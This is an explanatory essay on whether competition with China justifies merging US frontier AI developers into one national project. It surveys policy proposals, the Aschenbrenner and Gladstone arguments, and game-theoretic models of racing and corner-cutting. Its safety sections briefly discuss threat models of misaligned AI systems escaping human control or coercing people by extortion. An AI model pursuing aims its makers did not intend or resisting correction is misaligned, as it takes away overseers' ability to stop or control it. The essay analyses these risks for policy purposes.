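# Does the AI race with China justify a single national project?

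## What a single national project would be

A single national project for artificial intelligence (AI) would be one government-led organisation that does all of a country's frontier AI development and absorbs or forbids every rival domestic effort. Neither the United States nor China has such a project. The idea has had supporters in Washington since at least 2024, when a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Most supporters think China will build the most powerful systems first if the United States does not pool its effort.

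Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The phrase has no fixed technical threshold, so a system can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who speak of a race usually mean a race to AGI or superintelligence, often without saying which.

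The race narrative is the claim that states are competing to reach advanced AI first and that losing would be intolerable. The first part describes what governments are doing, and the second is a judgement about what is at stake. The first can be true even if the second is false, because governments may well be competing for something that a country could reach late without intolerable consequences.

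A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Legal ownership of the weights therefore protects a lead only to the extent that they are secured against theft.

### Who builds frontier AI

In the United States, companies build AI. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI, lists new models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and Google (Hydrogen and Neon). Elon Musk's xAI is also part of this small group. The same issue reports Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, so a government that wanted to take over the company would now have to deal with public shareholders as well as founders and venture funds.

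China's frontier developers are also mostly companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. The common American assumption that Beijing could nationalise such firms overnight is partly true but mostly misleading, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a comparison from mid-2026. The Chinese state can already shape what a company does by registering its models, reviewing its security, allocating computing power, buying its services and pairing it with state-owned enterprises. It therefore has less reason to seize a company, and a seizure could drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that made the company useful. The essay calls this "state steering". The idea helps correct the picture of a private American industry facing a Chinese government laboratory, but it also means that an outsider can learn little from a Chinese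 company's legal form about who is in charge of it.

### From regulation to merger

The Cairo Review describes nationalisation as a continuum, with formal seizure only at the far end, and says the important questions are who has custody of an AI system, who may release it, who gets access to it and who makes the final decision. Five arrangements, in order of increasing state involvement, differ on these questions.

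| Arrangement | Who owns the model weights | Who decides what to train | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The company | The company, within general rules | The company, and a regulator if the law gives it that power |
| Mandatory security standards | The company, which must guard them to a state standard | The company | The company, and the state where a site fails the standard |
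| Soft nationalisation | The company, in which the state may hold shares | The company, under state conditions or orders | The company and the state, often with no settled rule between them |
| Consortium of firms | The joint body or its members, depending on its charter | A joint board | The board, and the state if it holds a veto |
| Full merger under government direction | The state, or a body that it controls | The project's leadership, which answers to the government | The government |

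A real policy could mix these types. Regulation can also be much stronger than the word suggests. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government have authority to block training or release, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Congress had not passed such a law by then. If it did, the government could halt a training run without owning shares in the companies, and they would go on competing.

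Security standards are meant to prevent theft, and might require background checks on staff, isolated networks, guarded buildings and outside audits. The case for them does not depend on merging companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes security at the frontier companies as far too weak to withstand a determined attack by a hostile state, and treats insiders as a large part of the problem. It also warns about the supply chain. Most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and an American project that used them could install sabotaged components in its own data centres. A government facility using the same chips would face the same risk. Security rules give the state some power over companies, since an agency that grants clearances has a say in whom they can employ, but the companies still choose what to train.

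Soft nationalisation is state control over private developers through contracts, security rules, equity stakes or emergency powers, without a merger. The authors' comment on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the American government might come to control AI companies, distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The events of 2026 support this distinction fairly well. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military and for classified work, but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected. According to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*, it suggested that it might force the company to accept its terms by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. This would have given the government more control over Anthropic's models without any additional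 ownership.

Equity is another route. The Trump administration turned federal grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chip maker Intel and secured a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives Washington unusual power over that company's operations. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites both as signs that federal ownership and vetoes have come to feel normal. Neither company builds frontier AI, but the same legal technique would work for companies that do.

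Under soft nationalisation, it is hardest to establish who can stop the work. In 2026 the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. Officials believed they had learned of a way round its safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm, which suggests that a company hosting a model can also influence whether it is restricted. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody had settled who has the authority to delay or restrict a model, and that the agencies and companies improvised.

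A consortium would pool some or all of the companies' chips, researchers and safety work in a joint body. The country would have a single frontier developer if the consortium's charter committed members to train frontier models only through that body, even if the state played a minor role. It would still have several if members shared security and testing but kept training their own models.

A single national project, in the strict sense, is a full merger under government direction. The government would bring the weights, the chips and the leading researchers into one organisation and bar everyone else from comparable work. Managers could still object to a training run, and Congress or the courts could step in, but no other American developer would remain to do the work differently. The Cairo Review lists the obstacles to a direct takeover: compensation for the owners, liability, intellectual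 property, antitrust law and the Constitution. It expects Washington to try one only in a crisis or after milder forms of control have failed. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted a government AGI project in a 2024 essay. It found that, as of 21 May 2026, the companies had not merged voluntarily and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create such a project.

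### Three questions, often run together

Advocates of a national project tend to move quickly from the race with China to a merger of AI developers. That move involves three separate decisions: whether the United States should compete with China to reach advanced AI first, whether the state should lead the work, and whether the country should have only one frontier developer.

Some people want to compete with China but do not want the state to take over. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has written that the United States and its allies need a partnership between the state and the software industry to keep their dominance. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) stresses that he means cooperation, not nationalisation.

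Others want the state to lead but say little about a race. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI so that large technology companies do not sway public institutions. The newspaper Il Foglio objects that the slogan confuses state management of AI with technological sovereignty, meaning national control over data and the security of systems. Private Italian or European firms, it argues, could in theory provide that too. The American debate has a similar confusion, because "the country must control this technology" can mean anything from inspecting companies' security to having a ministry run AI.

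The number of frontier developers does not depend on who owns them. A government could buy every frontier company and leave them to compete under separate management, and a private company could become the only developer by buying its rivals. Centralisation means reducing several frontier developers to one, whether through a private takeover or a government merger. Some people also favour a single developer for a reason unrelated to China, which is that a company with no domestic competitor would be under less pressure to cut corners.

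Someone who thinks the United States must beat China needs further premises to justify a single project. To argue for state leadership, they must believe that companies working under contracts and rules would be too slow, too prone to leaks or too hard to direct. To argue for a single developer, they must believe that a combined team would achieve more than competing teams, or would be so much easier to guard that the loss of competition is worth it. These are claims about how organisations perform, so even good evidence that Beijing is racing does not establish them.

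An essay in the Cairo Review similarly objects that Anthropic's public position too often presents two claims as one. The first is that advanced AI requires strong safety governance, and the second is that the United States should preserve a decisive advantage over China. A reader can accept the first and still doubt the second.

### Public ownership without a race

Much of the support for public ownership in 2026 came from people with concerns other than the race with China. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes public ownership, lists the usual grounds for it as safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth. Only security has an obvious link to a foreign rival.

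Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues for partial public ownership of the largest AI companies on grounds of wealth and democratic control. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, payable in shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Fortune (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, values the fund at $7 trillion and estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions. Sanders says the public has a claim because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Reason replies that using past work does not create a debt or a right of ownership.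 Neither argument depends on China, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which fits poorly with trying to win a race. His bill would also leave the companies separate.

The government could share in AI developers' profits and still leave every decision about training to them. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, with other leading American developers contributing the same proportion of theirs to a common fund, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) favours such stakes if they stay passive, with capped or suspended votes and no power over what a model produces. He worries that a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once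 will regulate its own investment leniently.

Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes a harsher proposal in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October for the news site Zeteo, which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy oligarchs. He is scathing about a draft bill from Anthropic under which, on his reading, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) answered that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. If his description of the owners is right, it is a reason to remove them whether or not the US is in a race with China.

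In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders propose a public takeover of the two companies if investors lose faith in them, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. They place the proposal in an American tradition of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications.

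The best-known endorsement of a government project comes from Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, would be absorbed into it. In a question session on the social network X around the beginning of March 2026, he said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this "doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified networks, hours after Anthropic refused similar terms, and that Altman was answering critics of the deal. He said he was surprised that so many of them trusted unelected executives over officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and the voters. This argument about accountability doesn't settle whether the government should run one project or several.

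## The case that competition with China requires one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AGI was close.

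### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner (2024) thinks AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow quickly through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. At that speed, even a short lead in time would become a huge gap in capability. He compares the military result with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. A country with superintelligence might even find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them. That would give it a decisive advantage, meaning a capability gap large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers.

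Aschenbrenner doesn't think the United States would win such a race by default. China can build power stations and data centres quickly, and it can steal technology it hasn't developed itself. It might take the model weights or the algorithmic secrets, which are the researchers' know-how about training a model efficiently. He writes that protecting both against a foreign state would take an immense effort, and that the companies are not on track to do it. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner wants security to match that of the programme for the B-21, an American stealth bomber. A start-up can't vet its staff the way an intelligence agency can, and it can't threaten to retaliate against a hostile government. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the national security agencies to step in, and thinks they should. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 there will be "some form of government AGI project", and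 that the final stage of the work will be under way in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling secret intelligence.

Dubach calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner himself allows for outright nationalisation but thinks a joint venture is more likely, in which AI developers, cloud companies and the government work together under something like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Although formally a consortium, it would in practice operate as an arm of the national security state.

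He describes himself as a "big believer in the American private sector", but he makes an exception here, partly because of who would hold power. If a company built superintelligence, he argues, its chief executive might end up with more power than the elected government, and the Constitution does little to restrain such an executive. He contrasts this with American checks and balances, which "have held for over 200 years".

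He also thinks a lead matters for safety. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than humans, and he expects an intelligence explosion to be a very bad time to learn how. The danger is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. A country two years ahead could stop for some months to fix a fault, but a country two months ahead would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its lead. This part of the argument is the most likely to appeal to people who would rather slow down, because it implies that only a country with a large enough lead can do so.

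Much of this case depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Kannegieter (2024), in the national-security publication Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner bases his claim that AGI is imminent on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If superintelligence is twenty years off, the government has time to raise security at several companies and see whether that is enough. Aschenbrenner also argues more convincingly that a state must protect frontier AI than that there must be only one developer. He treats a merger as roughly what happens once the government takes the matter seriously, which may prove correct but doesn't show that a merger is desirable.

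### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later an official body took up the idea. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security, but it cannot make policy. Congress created it in 2000. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, writes in *The China Commission's Report* that its purpose is to keep tabs on both China and the executive branch. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 contained 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition goes beyond ordinary usage and is closer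 to superintelligence.

The commissioners named two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority, and funding, to contract with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company could then build a data centre knowing that the government would still be a customer when it opened. The defense secretary would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which puts an order at the front of the queue for defence purposes. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this could give the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sells, on capacity in existing data centres and on electrical transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the power came close to command and control of anything the project needed.

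Neither measure would require developers to merge, since a government can sign long contracts with three rival developers and give all three priority for chips. The text of the recommendation leaves the number of developers open, though the analogy with the Manhattan Project suggests a single organisation and people often cite the recommendation as a call for one.

Ball's main complaint was that the Commission gave no reasons for its recommendation. The report ran to nearly 800 pages and had a detailed section on AI competition, yet as far as he could tell the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation. He suspected that the Commission was testing how people would react to the idea. He asked whether AGI would be more like the atomic bomb or electricity, which every army needs but nobody would develop through a Manhattan Project. He also asked who would choose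 between the companies' different technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part. He doubted that the United States would win a command-and-control race, since China might build power supplies and concentrate chips in one place much faster, a capacity that Aschenbrenner cites as a reason to start a project.

Ball's doubt that AI would need data centres costing $100 billion has held up less well. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the largest cloud companies were soon expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, most of it for AI. Investors evidently thought the spending worthwhile, but that makes it harder to say what government money would add, which Ball also questioned.

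The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged the premise about China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. He also found elementary mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American politicians had warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, but new intelligence showed that it had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens. The mistakes suggest little more than careless drafting, since someone can get a product's name wrong and still be right about China. The missing evidence is more serious because the proposal might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, by Ball's estimate.

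Kuiken, who had put the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios in February 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had also relied on contracts. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This is a better argument than Helberg's because it doesn't depend on knowing what Beijing is doing. But it would also justify a crash programme in any field where a surprise would be damaging, and it's unclear what evidence could count against starting one.

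Kuiken was less convincing on loss of control. When Axios raised it, he said there were risks to confront along the way, but he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His reply addresses who should own the system, but American ownership will not help much if nobody can control it.

### What became of the recommendation

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. The AGI project, previously at the top of the Commission's list, is not among the nine of those ten that were published. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes the project. For AI chips, the commissioners proposed the much more modest step of having Chinese customers rent the more powerful ones through the cloud, under licence,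 instead of buying them.

The same report still applies this style of reasoning to quantum computing, calling for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. The commissioners presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. They warned that the first mover might gain an irreversible advantage.

By 2026 the Commission was worried about a different kind of AI competition. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March research paper, still cites the 2024 definition of AGI, but it is about open models, which anyone can download, and the data that Chinese factories produce when they use them. Because open models need less computing power to deploy, China could build up this advantage even if American controls on training chips worked. Merging American developers would not do much to prevent this either. In August Kuiken called a national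 data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a retelling of a Reuters report by the Shanghai outlet 观察者网.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on the AI supply chain. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, lists two main proposals on AI and chips. One would require independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. The other would require exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI project, so the Commission appears to have dropped the idea, even though Randall Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who defended it to Axios, were by then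 the Commission's chair and vice chair.

The commissioners also found in their 2026 report that a significant gap in computing power remained between the United States and China, and they attributed it mainly to American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If they are right, the United States has kept an important advantage without merging its developers, so such a drastic measure may not be necessary.

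### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, described a project in far more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*, released in April 2025. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies, and they visited data centres with former special forces soldiers. They redacted many passages, and most of their sources are anonymous, so readers have to take much of the report on trust.

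The Harrises report that one operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data centre. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take between six months and a year. The Harrises also say that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Their evidence therefore supports better security much more than it supports a merger.

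A former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights, and said managers left them unaddressed for months. Other researchers said that a single algorithmic insight might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Guarding the computers would not stop that. Vetting staff might, but it could exclude many foreign-born researchers, who a senior researcher at one company said made up well over half of its researchers.

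The Harrises fear that China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then copy its work, sabotage its computers and finish building the technology itself. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. They base this largely on the judgement of former officials, along with some public cases of theft, and offer no company-by-company proof.

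Under their plan, the United States would delay China's progress, secure American research, and only then push towards superintelligence. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. It would not run the research. Most of the specialists they consulted, including people inside the government, thought the government would do that badly, so the plan relies on a partnership with the existing companies. Private investors would keep funding AI capabilities in return for profits from any models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund.

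The Harrises also want intelligence operatives to disrupt rival projects from the first day, since every operator they spoke to thought defence alone would fail. They accept that China would notice the project's enormous electricity use, speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. They answer that private companies would provoke the same response as they neared superintelligence, and that China may already be pushing about as hard as it can. But if China could go much faster, its acceleration might erase some of the lead an American project gained by pooling resources.

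The Harrises take the risk of concentrated power more seriously than the Commission did. A few people, perhaps even one, could end up controlling superintelligence, and the Harrises don't think existing checks and balances would be enough. They suggest rules modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, under which several people must approve a major decision, and overseers who talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers. The project would also need a way to halt development after a serious security breach or if the system looked too hard to control. All of this would have to be in place before the system became powerful.

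Most of these recommendations do not require a single developer. The Harrises' preference for one project is clearest in their financing plan, which would direct private investment into a single effort, possibly after the leading companies merge.

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from premises to conclusion. Their claims fit together as follows.

1. **China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, or soon will be.** Helberg asserts this, the Harrises infer it from Chinese investment and secrecy, and Kuiken thinks it prudent to plan for a Chinese surprise. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

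2. **Coming first gives a decisive advantage.** The winner would have to gain more than a few good years of exports or a better air force. Its lead would have to last long enough, and matter enough militarily, for the loser to be at its mercy.

3. **One project would hold a larger lead than several firms, even after China responds.** A merged project could pool chips and researchers and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. Those gains must outweigh the loss of competition, the disruption of merging and whatever extra effort the project provokes in China.

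4. **One project would be at least as safe as several firms.** Aschenbrenner's reason is that a longer lead leaves more time to solve the problem of control. This only works if the people in charge would spend the time on safety.

5. **The cost in concentrated power is acceptable, and no milder measure would do.** A supporter has to show that oversight could restrain whoever ran the project. They also have to show that export controls, security standards and contracts with several companies would fall short.

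The last three claims carry the case for a merger, and they get much less attention from the people who make the argument.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, so it is less likely than any one of them. If the first claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later claim has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. A supporter can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance is enough to act on when the alternative may be permanent domination by a rival. But a merger would be hard to undo, and if it provoked China or gave the wrong people control of superintelligence at home, that damage could also be permanent.

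## The case that one project would be safer than several

Someone who doesn't mind whether America or China comes first can still want a single national project because they worry about humans losing control of AI. When several companies are developing it, that could happen if just one of them builds a system that nobody can stop.

Davidson and Hadshar compare one American project with several in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a note the research group Forethought released in December 2024. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. But they take the safety argument seriously, and some readers argued for it more strongly in the comments.

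### What a merger could do for safety

The most obvious benefit is that an American developer would have no domestic rival to cut corners against. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and staff to a company that doesn't. Davidson and Hadshar agree that a merger would reduce this pressure, but they aren't sure by how much. Teams inside one project can race each other too, and regulation could slow several companies at once. (Competition may also improve safety in some ways, which is part of the case for keeping several developers.)

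*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI companies, separates three reasons a developer keeps racing: it cares more about the near future than the distant one, other people bear part of the harm if disaster strikes, and it wants to win the contest. Merging the American companies into one project ends the contest between them but has much less effect on the other two, since the head of a government project can also be impatient, and people in other countries would still share the danger without having a say.

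Supporters also hope for a larger lead, which Aschenbrenner would use to pause and fix faults. Davidson and Hadshar call this somewhat paradoxical, because the United States would speed up now to go more slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable. But the people in charge might refuse to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

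A single project would also mean only one place to secure. Theft would not only reduce the lead but also make AI less safe, because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note used made-up odds to illustrate the risk of having several targets. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project, but must split its effort across three companies with different defences, it might have only a 33 percent chance against each. Even then, it would get into at least one about 70 percent of the time.

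The comparison assumes that attackers would try no harder against one national project than they do against a company today. Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably try harder, and sooner. They add that a merged project might be much bigger than the companies it replaced. Three companies with 100 employees each could become a project with 1,000, any of whom might leak something. Several sites would also be safe if each were secure enough, even if a single site could be more secure. One of the two authors expects that the government could give very strong protection to between two and five projects.

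A single project would also have a single authority able to stop it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes how, when there are several companies, each may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development at the frontier, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon backed him, but each of them still had to decide whether to go first. The director of a national project would have no domestic rivals to worry about, although a regulator with power over every company could also order them all to stop. The drawback of relying on one authority is that nobody else can stop the work if that authority makes a mistake.

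Another commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, which is that a merger would slow AI down. Readers disagreed about the historical precedents. The Manhattan Project clearly sped up the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on one before. One reader said fusion research slowed to a crawl after most of the money went to a single reactor design, while others blamed inadequate magnets and materials. A slower pace might well be good for safety, even if it came from bureaucracy rather than a plan. But a merger that slows AI down can hardly also help the US pull further ahead of China, so its supporters can't consistently use both arguments.

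### Each attempt as a further risk

The commenters' most interesting argument applies even if no project rushes. One of them compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are systems that do what their makers intended, and others are misaligned systems, which pursue aims nobody intended. More projects draw more balls, so somebody is more likely to draw a bad one, even if every project is equally careful.

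If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, a figure the commenter uses as an example, the chance of at least one such system is 5 percent with one project, about 14 percent with three and about 23 percent with five. This would matter less if a good system could protect people against a bad one, but the commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, because people are fragile and a capable system might get its way by extortion without killing many of them. If so, a well-behaved AGI built three months earlier would not help much. *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes the same possibility, and adds that small teams tend to be close behind large ones and can often reproduce their results with far fewer resources.

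The arithmetic assumes that the draws are independent, and they probably aren't. American developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in broadly similar ways. If they all share a mistaken assumption about how to make a system safe, then either all of them fail or none does, and the second and third projects add little risk. Each new generation of models also counts as a draw, so a national project that trains five generations has drawn five times. The commenter really wants a very controlled process, in which people inspect each system carefully, use the good ones to improve safety research, and don't build another until they are confident about it. A merger would make such a process easier to impose but wouldn't create one.

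The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment. They thought it plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch", whereas the commenter had assumed that one bad apple spoils it. A single responsible company might find a reliable alignment method and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger that changed everybody's behaviour. One of the authors would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. They also feared a misaligned system with no competitors more than one surrounded by well-behaved systems.

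Whether this reply works depends on how powerful the systems are. Today a company can survive a rival's bad model, and evidence from one laboratory can change practice in the others. The same author conceded that the balance could easily reverse once an AI can design weapons that could end the world. The author later became more worried about racing, and guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six. That view is reasonable, and it implies that some consolidation could help even if a full merger went too far.

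### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of how rivals push each other into taking risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and is otherwise safe.

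A team values its own safe system at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe system first, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the second team is behind the leader by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To win, the second team has to accept a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and builds a safe system with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

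s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of up to s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. If it tries to be more careful than that, its rival gains by cutting corners, and the leader has to cut them too to stay ahead. If the rival has drawn level, the leader takes no precautions.

The rest of the paper covers the case where capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is high, skill affects the result more than skipping precautions does. The table gives results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for µ = 2 and e = 1.

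| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Reducing the number of teams lowers the risk a lot here. If the five teams were four American companies and one Chinese company, merging the American companies would leave two teams and cut the risk with full information from 67 to 42 percent. The benefit may be larger than this, because the model gives the merged team no extra capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the best way to reduce the number of teams. But having fewer teams raises the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 10, the risk is 0.5 percent with five teams and 1.3 percent with two, because only weak teams cut corners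 and the winner among five is rarely weak.

The paper reports, as a surprising result, that teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to take risks. Read literally, this favours a secretive national project, but the paper adds that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach agreements.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), finds something similar about the number of competitors. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. The paper concludes only that consolidation can improve matters in some environments. A national project might also enlarge the pool. If the government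 added a great deal of money, AGI would arrive sooner, and in the model extra resources can raise or lower the risk.

### A merger with China still in the race

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention in a footnote that it could vary. In the example below, I extend their model by letting enmity differ between teams, using invented numbers.

An American leader now has two rivals, another American company and China. The leader wants to be safe enough to suit itself, but if it is too careful, either rival could gain by being less careful. The smaller of the two rivals' values of Δ/e therefore sets the limit on its caution, where Δ is how far behind the rival is and e is how hostile it is. The American rival is close behind (Δ = 0.1) but not very hostile (e = 0.4). China is further behind (Δ = 0.3) but would hate to lose (e = 0.9).

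| Situation | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by China | Leader's safety s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Merger, China doesn't react | None | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Merger, China is frightened and speeds up | None | 0.2/1.0 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before the merger, the leader cuts corners because the friendlier rival is so close behind. Merging the two raises safety from 0.25 to 0.33. But if the merger convinces China that an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, and China responds by closing a third of the gap, safety falls to 0.20, which is lower than if the American companies had stayed apart.

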